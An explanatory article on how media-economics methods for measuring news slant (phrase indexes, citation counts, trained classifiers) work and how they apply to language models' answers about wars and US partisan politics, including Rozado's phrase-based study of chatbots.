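# Measuring the slant of language models on particular wars with methods from media economics

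## What slant is and why wars are a hard case for measuring it

Slant is a consistent tendency of a text or speaker to favour one side of a dispute, through wording or the choice of sources or facts. A text can be slanted without containing a false statement. Since the early 2000s economists have measured the slant of American newspapers and news programmes, often by comparing what they publish with what politicians of known allegiance say in Congress. People now also ask chatbots, which run on language models, about the news, including wars. The economists' methods might show whether a model's answers favour Russia or Ukraine, or Israel or Hamas, but wars lack several things that made slant easier to measure in American news.

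*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) opens with a battle that US troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News began its story by reporting that US forces "killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight others" while fighting off ambushes on their convoys. Al Jazeera's English-language website gave the same number of dead but attributed it to the US military, and added that commanders "admitted they had no proof to back up their claims". It also reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including one child. Fox's opening paragraph did not mention the hospital, and Al Jazeera did not mention the prisoners. Every sentence in both accounts could be true, but a Fox reader would come away thinking that US troops had defended themselves successfully, while an Al Jazeera reader would doubt the military's claim and think that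 civilians had been killed.

### Favouring a side without a false statement

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) turns the Samarra example into a definition of slant. Some state of the world θ, which the reader cannot observe, favours either side L or side R. In the paper these stand for the American left and right, but they could also stand for two belligerents. An outlet gathers facts *s* and follows a reporting strategy σ, a rule that turns the facts into a published report *n*. Strategy σ is slanted towards R relative to another strategy σ′ if an outlet that follows σ tends to shift a reader's beliefs towards R when the reader thinks it follows σ′.

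The exact definition uses the probability that a reader, updating by Bayes' rule, assigns to θ = R after seeing the report. For any threshold, the chance that this probability exceeds the threshold must be at least as high under σ as under σ′. The two rules must also be able to produce the same set of reports, and the reports must keep their relative meaning. The definition compares two reporting rules without comparing either to the truth. It assumes the reader is mistaken about how the outlet reports, since a reader who knew could correct for it.

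An outlet distorts when it misstates the facts it has. If Fox had reported that there were no civilian bodies at the hospital, either it or Al Jazeera would have been distorting. An outlet omits when it leaves out a fact that would have moved the reader the other way. Gentzkow and colleagues class needless omission with distortion, and their example is an outlet that cannot invent scandals but can omit them. It leans towards R if it omits the scandals of R's party more readily than those of L's. They use the term "filtering" when an outlet has many facts and limited room. Filtering covers both selecting facts and rounding them off into summaries, such as Fox's "at least 54" and the New York Times's "as many as 54" for the same number.

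They knew of no systematic evidence on which form is more common, though they thought filtering played a large role. Groseclose and Milyo, in *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), went further and expected hundreds or thousands of "sins of omission" for every fabricated story. In 2002 the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, but did not mention that this was a tiny part of the federal budget. The report was accurate, and conservatives were more likely than liberals to bring it up.

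Wording can also slant a report without changing its facts. American conservatives coined "death tax" for what others call the estate tax. In war coverage, the choice is often how much doubt to cast on a source. AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025), in *Media Coverage of War Victims*, analysed more than 14,000 articles on the first year of the Gaza war and found that journalists attached words of doubt to Palestinian casualty figures more often than to Israeli ones, for instance by attributing them to a "Hamas-controlled" health ministry. They also found a difference in which stories were told. The New York Times mentioned one individual Israeli for every six mentions of Israelis as a group, and one individual Palestinian for every twelve mentions of Palestinians as a group. Fact-checking individual articles would not reveal either pattern.

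Factual error is therefore distinct from slant. A chatbot that gets dates and death tolls wrong is inaccurate, but its errors make it slanted only if they consistently favor one side. Groseclose and Milyo write that their definition "has nothing to do with the honesty or accuracy" of an outlet. Slant and inaccuracy may still occur together in practice. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, argue for predicting factuality and bias jointly because heavily biased media are less likely to be factual.

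Researchers have begun to apply such distinctions to the answers of language models. A grading guide in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists cherry-picked facts, missing historical background and a focus on one side's failures, and gives the direction in which each tilts an answer. But the lists differ between studies, so two studies that both report "bias" may have counted different things. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) separates three meanings of political bias alone: explicit praise or blame, the choice of issues, and presenting the same facts as success or failure.

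### How economists measure it

One family of methods measures slant by similarity of language. The standard example is the index in *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which gives a newspaper a Republican score if it uses the phrases that Republican politicians use. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) presents a variant that uses a fine-tuned language model, and its scores match the slant that human readers perceive more closely than those of earlier methods do.

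Groseclose and Milyo counted how often news outlets and members of Congress cited the same think tanks and policy groups, which let them score an outlet without deciding whether a given think tank was left-wing. In their simplified example, the New York Times cites one of two think tanks twice as often as the other. They find the member of Congress whose speeches show the same two-to-one ratio and give the newspaper that member's ideological score, which comes from voting records.

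Another approach is to study how outlets cover events. In *The Balanced US Press* (2015), Puglisi and Snyder reason that an outlet leans Democratic if it covers Republican scandals more heavily or more harshly than Democratic ones. Puglisi (2016), in *Empirical Studies of Media Bias*, treats the amount of coverage and its tone as separate measures. Tone can vary even when the event is a single number. Lott and Hassett, whose work Groseclose and Milyo discuss, compared headlines on official economic statistics, where the same release can become "GDP Rises 5 Percent" or "GDP Growth Less Than Expected".

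Economists have also used newspapers' endorsements of candidates to measure the papers' slant. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a questionnaire in which the model rates statements or chooses among fixed answers.

These methods have no benchmark of unbiased reporting. Gentzkow and Shapiro state that their index compares newspapers with one another and not with any "true" standard. Groseclose and Milyo also claim only relative assessments, just as Boston is colder than Baltimore on any thermometer. An alternative is to list all the facts relevant to a story and check whether a report gives a fair sample of them. Groseclose and Milyo call this perhaps the better ideal for a journalist, but close to impossible for a researcher, since someone would have to decide where the list ends and which experts are too obscure to include.

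A deeper obstacle is that the selection of facts, unlike their distortion, has no natural zero. Distortion has one because a truthful report is at least as informative as a distorted one, whatever the reader wants to decide. But Gentzkow and colleagues show that a rule that always picks the facts most favourable to R serves some decisions best, a rule that favours L serves others, and a rule halfway between them "has no special normative status".

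Puglisi and Snyder partly solved this problem by placing newspapers and voters on the same scale. American newspapers recommend votes on state ballot propositions, and citizens then vote on the same propositions, so researchers can tell whether a newspaper is to the left or right of the median voter. On average, newspapers were almost exactly at the median. This comparison gives a useful political centre but not a test of accuracy, since a majority of voters can be wrong about a matter of fact.

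### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates again. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to answer users. Post-training then turns it into a conversational model, using example dialogues and rewards for answers that human or automated raters prefer. The prompt is the text the model responds to, made up of the user's question and any standing instructions from the company.

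Because a model draws each fragment of its answer at random, the same prompt can yield different answers, and a single answer is weak evidence about the model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, therefore put twenty statements about the Ukraine war to three models ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or documents when answering. An answer about last week's missile strike may then carry the slant of the pages retrieved, and it can change overnight even if the model stays the same.

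People often suspect influences such as owners, reporters and readers when a newspaper is slanted. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a political researcher who studies how Americans perceive slant in chatbots, names the training data, the instructions given during reinforcement learning (the reward-based part of post-training) and the policies that companies add as possible sources of a model's slant.

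The audience for news from chatbots is small but growing. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. The figures come from the institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), for which YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about links, 9% used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So by their own account, more than half of the users do not regularly see the reporting behind the answer.

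### What makes a war harder

*Ideology in the News Media* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2013) describes its text-based index as "portable to other settings" because a program can build it without human coders. Applying the index to a war tests that claim in several ways.

Congress is unusually convenient for measuring slant because its members debate in one language, largely about the same bills, and nearly all belong to one of two parties. The sides in a war share no legislature, and the obvious substitute, each side's media, does not cover the same subjects. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, shows that Russia's English-language state media covered world affairs such as the Libyan civil war and Edward Snowden's asylum, while Ukraine's kept largely to Ukrainian figures and subjects. A careless index built on those articles would count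 a mention of Libya as pro-Russian. The coverage overlaps far more in the two countries' own languages.

Even when both sides write about the war in Ukraine, they may not address the same claims. Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, gathered 246,229 articles on the war from eleven outlets in five countries. They found that the outlets build incompatible accounts through attribution and choice of topic, without directly refuting each other. Some wording is also required by law. The Russian government announced a "special military operation" in February 2022 and within 48 hours forbade media in Russia to call it a war, so the phrase indicates that an outlet is subject to Russian law, whatever its writers think.

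Language adds a complication that the American studies never faced. Mohanty and colleagues represent Ukraine by the English versions of three outlets, two of which address readers abroad, and they translate the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* into English by machine. Comparing phrases between the two countries' outlets therefore partly means comparing an editor's English with a translation program's. A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. Chupilkin subtracted agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements from agreement with pro-Russian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, and got −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian from the same models. Both scores lean towards Ukraine, but neither is a better measure of the models' slant than the other.

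Slant in war coverage is also hard to measure because wars seldom produce an accurate record of the facts in time. Nakov and colleagues cite an old observation from communication research that departures from truth can be measured only against an accurate record, such as a trial transcript. AlShebli and colleagues recount that during the first year of the war in Gaza, foreign reporters could enter only on visits controlled by the Israeli military, so news organisations depended on local journalists and disputed casualty figures. Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2005 model predicts more slant in this setting, because an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has reason to report what its audience already believes. That incentive weakens only if the truth is likely to come out soon, and they give coverage of foreign wars as one example where it comes out late.

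The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. AlShebli and colleagues counted about one story on Palestinian casualties for every story on Israeli casualties at the BBC, CNN and the New York Times, and about eight to one at Al Jazeera English. Compared with the other three, Al Jazeera appears to favour the Palestinians. But there were roughly twenty Palestinian casualties for every Israeli one by the end of that year, and measured against that ratio, all four outlets gave Israeli casualties more than their share of stories, the Western outlets far more so than Al Jazeera. The researchers call the ratio a crude baseline and grant that a sudden massacre at the start of a war will draw extra attention, but counting articles cannot settle how much extra attention is justified.

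One side in a war may be right more often than the other, so the midpoint between them is not necessarily neutral. Groseclose and Milyo argue that a newspaper that printed equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable stories about the economy under President Clinton was even-handed only if the economy was average. Suppose that one army shells a hospital and its government denies it. An accurate answer about the shelling will resemble the other government's press releases, and a measure based on resemblance will count that accuracy as slant. Chupilkin specifies that the labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" mark the direction of a statement, not whether it is true.

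Researchers also cannot rely on the left–right scale, although tested tools exist for it. In several European countries, parties of the far left and the far right have both opposed arming Ukraine. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) nevertheless used language models to label BBC and Guardian articles as left, centre or right, before and during the Ukraine war. The left-leaning share of the BBC's coverage rose from 22% to 33% with labels from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but fell with labels from BERT, an older model from Google. Even if the two models had agreed, their labels would not show whether the BBC had moved closer to Kyiv or to Moscow.

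## How economists score a newspaper's slant from its phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro built their 2010 index to find out why American newspapers differ in slant. Earlier researchers had mostly collected and coded news stories by hand, so they could cover only a few outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro used a program to do the counting and scored 433 daily newspapers, which had 74% of the country's daily circulation, on what they printed in 2005. They left out opinion pieces where the archives allowed it, and Associated Press stories because some papers do not archive them.

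A program first uses speeches in Congress to measure how strongly each phrase is associated with a speaker's politics. It then counts the same phrases in a newspaper and calculates which politics would best explain how often they appear.

### Choosing the phrases

The speeches come from the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in the House and Senate. A script identified the speaker of each passage in the 2005 volume, deleted very common words such as "to" and "the", and reduced the remaining words to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" count as one phrase. It then counted every phrase of two or three consecutive words.

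Gentzkow and Shapiro also needed a number for each legislator's politics. Party membership is too coarse, so they used George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the legislator's district or state in the 2004 presidential election. This share correlates highly with two common measures of ideology based on roll-call votes, and their findings also hold with those measures.

They use the federal tax on the property of people who have died to show how a phrase can carry political information. A Republican staffer explained that "estate tax" sounds like a tax on the wealthy and "death tax" like a tax on everyone. The staffer also said that the party had trained its members to say "death tax", and the counts for 2005 suggest that the training worked.

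| Speakers in Congress | "death tax" | "estate tax" | "death tax" as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 365 | 46 | 89% |
| Democrats | 35 | 195 | 15% |

Newspapers differed in the direction their reputations suggest. The Washington Post, widely seen as more liberal than the Washington Times, used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the Times used it only 1.3 times as often. "Death tax" therefore made up about 7% of the Post's uses of the two phrases, a smaller share than for Democrats in Congress. But "estate tax" is also the name in the tax code, so a reporter with no politics who followed the statute would look like a Democrat on this pair of phrases. The index cannot separate ordinary usage from partisan usage where the two coincide.

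Congress used millions of different phrases in 2005, too many to process in full, so Gentzkow and Shapiro shortened the list in two steps. They first dropped phrases that newspapers print very rarely or very often. They kept a two-word phrase if it appeared in 200 to 15,000 headlines in a newspaper database covering 2000 to 2005, and a three-word phrase if it appeared in 5 to 1,000. They also dropped any phrase that appeared in the text of more than 400,000 documents. This step removed procedural phrases such as "yield the remainder of my time", which the majority party uses more often, and common phrases such as "third quarter". They call the cutoffs arbitrary but report that tighter ones do not change their results.

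They then ranked the remaining phrases by how unevenly the parties used them. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The ranking uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

The numerator is zero when the phrase takes up the same share of both parties' speech, and it grows as the shares diverge. (The textbook formula also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but that total is the same for every phrase of a given length and does not affect the ranking.)

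Chi-squared gives little weight to a phrase that one Republican happened to say once and no Democrat said at all. A plain ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would be simpler, but it would rank any such phrase at the top. If in 2005 Congress had said only the 641 phrases in the table, "death tax" would score 0.53, while a phrase that a single Republican used once would score about 0.0009 with the same party totals.

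Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-ranking phrases of each length. The average newspaper used these 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005, and even papers in the lowest quarter by circulation averaged more than 4,000.

Some of the phrases are rival names for the same thing. When President Bush proposed to reform Social Security, the state pension, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". In the Record, "personal accounts" is among the most Republican phrases and "private accounts" among the most Democratic. On foreign policy, "global war on terror" is strongly Republican and "war in Iraq" is Democratic.

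Other phrases reflect a subject more than a way of describing it. The Democratic list includes "Rosa Parks", "minimum wage" and "credit card", and the Republican list includes "Saddam Hussein", "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry". A newspaper can therefore get a Republican score by using Republican wording or by covering the subjects that Republicans talk about, and the index combines both.

### Turning phrases into a score

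Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the ideology of each member of Congress, *y*, by Bush's share of the vote in the member's constituency. For each phrase, they fitted a straight line across members that predicts *f*, the phrase's share of all the listed phrases the member used, from *y*. The intercept, *a*, is the expected *f* for a member whose constituency gave Bush no votes, and the slope, *b*, is the change in *f* as Bush's share goes from 0 to 1. The slope is positive for phrases that Republicans favour and negative for those that Democrats favour.

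With a newspaper the problem runs the other way, because its phrase frequencies are known and its ideology is not. If the paper followed the congressional pattern exactly, a single value of *y* would make *a* + *by* equal to *f* for all 1,000 phrases. No real paper does, so the score is the value of *y* that brings the predictions closest to the actual frequencies, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors:

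score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Both sums run over the 1,000 phrases. A phrase with a slope of zero drops out, and phrases with steep slopes count most.

In an invented example with two phrases, "death tax" has *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, and "estate tax" has *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −0.4. A legislator from a district where nobody voted for Bush would say "death tax" 30% of the time, and one from a district where everyone did would say it 70% of the time. If a newspaper prints "death tax" 45% of the time and "estate tax" 55% of the time, "death tax" contributes 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.3) = 0.06 to the numerator, and "estate tax" contributes −0.4 × (0.55 − 0.7) = 0.06. The denominator is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the newspaper's score is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

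A score of 0.375 means that the newspaper's language resembles that of a member of Congress whose constituency gave Bush 37.5% of the two-party vote. It does not mean that 37.5% of the paper's articles are Republican, or that the paper has a 37.5% chance of being Republican. A score of 0.5 would not make the paper neutral, only similar in language to a member from an evenly divided constituency. The average newspaper scored about 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A paper at 0.375 would therefore be unusually Democratic for an American daily, although a district with that vote would not be unusual in Congress.

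Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the newspaper in the invented example printed only "estate tax", its score would be −0.75, which is impossible for a district's vote share.

Similarly, a large share of the phrase count for the Chicago Defender, a newspaper with a mainly Black readership, came from "African American", which strongly predicts liberal politics in Congress. The newspaper's score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped it from the sample.

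The Defender had an obvious reason to print "African American" often, whatever its politics. The index is right on average only if a newspaper's departures from the congressional pattern are unrelated to the slopes of the phrases, and here the Defender departed widely from that pattern on a phrase with a steep slope. Gentzkow and Shapiro could catch the error because the result was absurd, but a smaller error of the same kind would have looked like slant.

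### How far to trust the score

Gentzkow and Shapiro first tested the index on members of Congress, scoring them as if they were newspapers. The scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' ideology, as measured by the Bush vote. Squaring the correlation shows that ideology accounts for 37% of the variation in scores. The other 63% is noise, and noise may make up the same share of the variation between newspapers.

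That proportion is only a rough guide. The test used the same speeches that had produced the slopes, which makes the index look more accurate than it is. But newspapers' scores may be steadier than legislators', because a newspaper uses the phrases thousands of times a year and many legislators use them much less often.

A later step in their analysis gives some support to the 63% figure. They estimated how much more readily people in Republican zip codes read newspapers with Republican scores. Noise in the scores makes this relationship look weaker than it is, and if 63% of the variation is noise, the true relationship should be about 2.7 times as strong as their first estimate. When they corrected for the noise by using only the part of each paper's score that the vote in its home market could predict, the estimate grew by a factor of 2.6. The corrected estimate has a wide margin of error,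 though, so the close match may be partly luck.

The only direct test on newspapers compared the index with ratings by users of the website Mondo Times, who place newspapers on a scale from liberal to conservative. Among papers with at least two ratings and at least 25,000 uses of the phrases, the correlation was 0.40. Even a perfect index would have had a correlation below 1, because most papers had only a few ratings and users judged the editorials along with the news. Still, a correlation of 0.40 gives little confidence in a comparison between two particular papers.

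Economists can tolerate this much noise because they look for patterns across hundreds of newspapers, where much of it averages out. Someone scoring a single chatbot does not have that advantage. Collecting more answers from the chatbot would reduce the noise from small counts, but it would not fix a problem like the Defender's, which would recur in every batch.

### Training a model to recognise the sides

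Later researchers have moved from ranked lists of phrases to classifiers, models that learn from labelled texts to tell which side a new text belongs to. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020) studied whether Fox News, the conservative cable channel, affects the language of local newspapers, and found that papers moved to the right where more people watched Fox. Their classifier still works with phrases, but it uses 14,224 of them and learns a weight for each from about 183,000 speeches in Congress.

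In the model, the probability that a speaker uses a given phrase is proportional to exp(α + φK), where K is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat, α reflects how common the phrase is, and φ is its partisan weight. The estimation penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This limits finite-sample bias, which makes the parties falsely appear to differ when there are few observations for many possible phrases. An article's score is the average weight of the listed phrases in it, and an article with a positive score counts as Republican. A newspaper's slant is the share of its articles that count as Republican.

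This classifier assigns 64% of the speeches to the correct party. That is a modest result, because it was trained on those same speeches and always answering "Democrat" would have been right 55% of the time. It is better at ranking whole outlets. It classifies 48% of transcripts of prime-time shows on Fox as Republican, compared with 34% on MSNBC, a more liberal channel. None of these transcripts were used in training.

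On the same scale, the average local newspaper scores 36%, which seems to put it next to MSNBC. But many articles contain no phrase with a partisan weight, and the calculation treats them as not Republican. Without these neutral texts, Fox scores 58%, MSNBC 40% and the average newspaper 52%, which puts the newspaper closer to Fox. Many of a chatbot's answers about a war might also contain no phrase that indicates a slant, and whether they are counted could change its score just as much.

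Short texts are also hard to score, because a single phrase can determine the result. Widmer and colleagues had access to only about the first 80 words of each article. One article with a very high Republican score, from the Chattanooga Times Free Press, defends Israel's security wall against criticism from the United Nations. Its score of 2.50 is exactly the weight of the phrase "harm comes", which was evidently the only phrase in the preview that counted. The article takes a side in a conflict, but that phrase has little to do with the article's position.

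The weights also go out of date, so Widmer and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four periods. The average newspaper's Republican share was 21% for 2001–2004 and 36% for 2005–2008, but the rise is no evidence that newspapers moved to the right, because the model and the sample of papers both changed. A researcher who retrains a classifier each year to track a chatbot's slant would face the same problem.

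### Classifiers that take in whole passages

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, the October 2026 study of journalists who change newspapers, uses a classifier built on RoBERTa instead of phrase counts. RoBERTa is a language model trained to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. Because it uses context, the same phrase can count differently in different sentences.

The researchers also changed the reference texts. They collected news articles that politicians had shared on Twitter and labelled each one with the politician's party, for a total of 182,538 examples. They used a language model to find and remove tweets that criticised the shared article, about 3% of the total. Since Democrats had shared more than twice as many articles as Republicans, they weighted the examples so that both parties counted equally in each month.

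This classifier learns from news articles and scores other news articles, so its reference texts are closer to the texts under study than those of the 2010 index, which applies a pattern from political speeches to newspapers. But its training labels depend on the assumption that politicians share articles that suit their side.

RoBERTa can process only about the first 500 words of an article. On articles the researchers had held back from training, the classifier identified the party of the politician who shared the article with 82% accuracy, averaged over the two parties. It scores each article from 0 to 1, and higher scores are more Republican. The New York Times averages 0.26, the Wall Street Journal 0.44, and all newspapers together 0.47. The average newspaper on the 2010 index also scored 0.47, but this is a coincidence, because that index is in units of Bush's vote share and the classifier's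 score reflects how likely it is that a Republican shared the article.

To test whether the classifier agrees with human readers, the researchers used an earlier collection of political news articles from 2013. Two paid online workers had rated how favourable each article was to either party, and one of them did not know which outlet had published it. The researchers tried to predict that worker's rating for each of 5,673 articles.

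| Predictor of the rating | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based model | 1.3% |
| FastText, a simpler classifier | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 8.4% |
| The other human rater | 15.1% |

The classifier's 8.4% is more than half the 15.1% for a second person who read the same article. People agree so little about the slant of a single article that no measure could match one reader's ratings closely. When the researchers put all three automated measures into one regression, the phrase-based model added almost nothing to the other two. They also left out the articles the rater had found balanced and split the rest at the median into a more Democratic and a more Republican group, once by the human ratings and once by each automated score. The classifier put more than 70% of these articles in the same group as the rater.

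The phrase-based model in this comparison follows a method that Gentzkow and Shapiro published with Matt Taddy in 2019, not the 2010 index. The researchers trained it on the same shared articles as RoBERTa. It scored articles one at a time, while the 2010 index pools a newspaper's output for a whole year. The result is therefore good evidence that phrases are a weak guide to the slant of a single article, but it does not show that they fail for a whole outlet.

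For whole outlets, the study compares its scores with the 2010 index in a scatter plot but does not report a correlation. The plot leaves out one outlet that had a negative score on the 2010 index. Even a reported correlation would be hard to interpret, because the index describes newspapers in 2005 and the classifier describes them between 2013 and 2018. By the classifier's scores, several national dailies, including the Wall Street Journal, moved quickly to the left after the 2016 election, so some disagreement between the two measures could reflect real change.

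Anyone can inspect a phrase list, whereas with a neural classifier researchers have to estimate afterwards which words influenced its scores. In this case, the words that pushed scores most strongly towards the Democrats included "climate" and "inequality", but also "Detroit" and "Elijah", probably from the name of the Democratic congressman Elijah Cummings. "Texas", "Breitbart" and even "said" pushed scores towards the Republicans. The classifier had evidently learned something about where articles came from as well as how they were written.

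To measure how much this mattered, the researchers trained a version of the classifier on articles from which a language model had removed American place names. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79%, and to 75% when they also removed the names of people and organisations, wider geographical terms and dates. In a separate test, accuracy was 83% when the same outlets appeared in both the training and test articles, and 77% when the test articles came from outlets not in the training articles, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

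Most of the classifier's accuracy therefore does not depend on names and places. But the researchers kept the full version because it agreed best with the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.31 against 0.22 for the version with the most removed. They wanted to predict how slanted an article would seem to readers, who may take the same hints from names and places.

They also checked whether the scores merely reflect subject matter. They sorted the articles into 17 topics and found that differences between topics accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. When journalists moved to another newspaper, their scores shifted about three-quarters of the way towards the new paper's usual level, while the topics they wrote about hardly changed. However, the topics are very broad, and an editor can favour a party by choosing which stories to run within a topic such as "Politics and government".

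Names and places would cause more trouble in coverage of a war. Ukrainian and Russian outlets report from different cities and quote different officials, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly without learning anything about how either side presents the fighting. Researchers could not detect this from high accuracy on held-back articles, and a chatbot's answer could be scored as Ukrainian just because it mentioned Kharkiv more often than Belgorod.

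## Applying the phrase index to language models: the study of US partisan language

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used the older method of counting phrases to compare the output of 28 language models with speeches in the US Congress. All 20 of the conversational models wrote more like Democrats than like Republicans. To Rozado's knowledge, nobody had used the method on AI systems before.

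The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published the study. The finding matches a common conservative complaint about chatbots, but Rozado put the prompts, answers and ratings online, so readers can redo the counts.

### How Rozado built the index

The speeches come from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022, whereas the 2010 index used a single year. Rozado removed common English words and terms that Congress overuses, such as "chairman" and "yielded". A program then counted every pair of consecutive words and ranked the pairs with the 2010 index's chi-squared formula.

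Many of these phrases are rare outside Congress. To filter them out, Rozado sampled 5,000 New York Times articles from each year and kept a phrase only if it was among the 200,000 most frequent in that sample. Rozado also removed the 100 most frequent phrases, because many were generic terms such as "New York", and then took the 1,000 most partisan remaining phrases for each party. The Democratic list includes "affordable care", "gun violence" and "voting rights", and the Republican list includes "southern border", "religious freedom" and "government spending". Like the 2010 index, the lists mix differences in how the parties describe a subject with differences in which subjects they discuss.

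Unlike a newspaper, a language model writes only when someone prompts it. Rozado asked each model for policy recommendations on 27 topics, using 30 prompts per topic, such as "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning" followed by the topic. He also used 15 prompts for each of 290 public figures, mostly American politicians, judges and journalists but also leaders of other Western countries. Each model therefore wrote 810 texts on policy and 4,350 on people, so about five in six of the texts used to score a model are about a person.

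The conversational models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok. Rozado added six base models and two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose makers had deliberately trained them on politically skewed text.

### From phrase counts to a score

The 2010 index fits a line across individual legislators. Rozado instead pooled each party's speeches and calculated which party's mix of phrases was closer to the model's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

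Here a distribution is a list of 2,000 shares that add up to 1, one for each phrase. Let P be the model's shares, Q a party's shares, and M the average of the two, phrase by phrase. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the model and the party use the phrases in the same proportions, because M then equals both P and Q and every logarithm is zero. It is 1 if they have no phrases in common. Comparing P with Q directly, without the average, would give an infinite result whenever the model used a phrase that the party never used.

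Rozado's score is the distance to the Democrats minus the distance to the Republicans:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model is closer to the Democrats. In 2005, Republicans chose "death tax" over "estate tax" 89% of the time, and Democrats did so 15% of the time. If the score used only these two phrases, a hypothetical model that chose "death tax" 30% of the time would be 0.024 from the Democrats and 0.283 from the Republicans, which gives a score of about −0.26.

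The score depends only on the mix of listed phrases, so a model that hardly ever uses them can score the same as one that uses them in every paragraph. Unlike the 2010 index, the score is not measured in a constituency's vote share, so −0.26 does not correspond to any particular kind of Democrat. Rozado got similar results with two other ways of comparing the frequencies.

### What the four measures found

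Every conversational model had a negative score. The base models' scores were also negative but much closer to zero. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic than Republican phrases, as its makers intended, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican than Democratic phrases.

Rozado checked the index on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores for each outlet and year correlated at 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that sorts American media into five groups from left to right. The 2010 index's correlation with readers' ratings of newspapers was half as high, but the two checks used different outlets and raters.

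The check is good evidence that the index can rank news outlets. It doesn't show which score is neutral, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation at 0.80. Some of the correlation also probably comes from the outlets' choice of subjects, with conservative outlets writing more about the southern border, for example. Rozado chose the subjects for the models.

The study includes three other measures. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated each text about a public figure as negative, neutral or positive. For the third measure, Rozado gave every model three online political questionnaires, ten times each. The conversational models were left of centre on average on all three measures. Their policy advice was mostly left-leaning, and they wrote more positively about left-of-centre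 figures.

This agreement is weaker support than four separate studies would provide, because the phrase counts and both sets of ratings use the same answers. One model also produced both sets of ratings, so any slant it has could affect both.

The measures disagreed about base models, which leaned mildly left in their texts but scored near the centre on the questionnaires. Rozado suspects that the questionnaire result is noise, because base models often answer such questions incoherently, even after seeing examples of how to answer, and random answers tend to average out near the middle. Incoherence could also hide slant in their longer texts, so Rozado acknowledges that the gap between base and conversational models does not establish that post-training adds slant. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring perplexity, or how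 poorly a model predicts a given text, on the words of different parties, which does not require base models to write anything.

Rozado also ranked the models by converting each of the four measures to standard deviations from the average model and taking the mean. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B and xAI's Grok ranked as the least slanted conversational models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as the most slanted. Rozado warns that a different mix of measures might produce a different order. Grok's position did change in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared models' preferences on bills with the votes of members of Congress and found Grok among the most Democratic-leaning. Most models in that comparison were moderate by congressional standards. Llama 3.1 leaned Democratic in its 8-billion-parameter version and Republican in its 70-billion-parameter version.

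### Other ways to get a Democratic score

RightwingGPT's weak score is a reason to doubt that a score of zero means politically neutral. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" or "marine corps", but calls this speculative. If it is true, politically neutral writing in ordinary English will score as Democratic. The New York Times filter could make this worse, because it removes phrases that the Times seldom prints. The Times is well to the left of the average newspaper on the classifier scores described earlier, so the removed phrases may include some of the most distinctive Republican wording.

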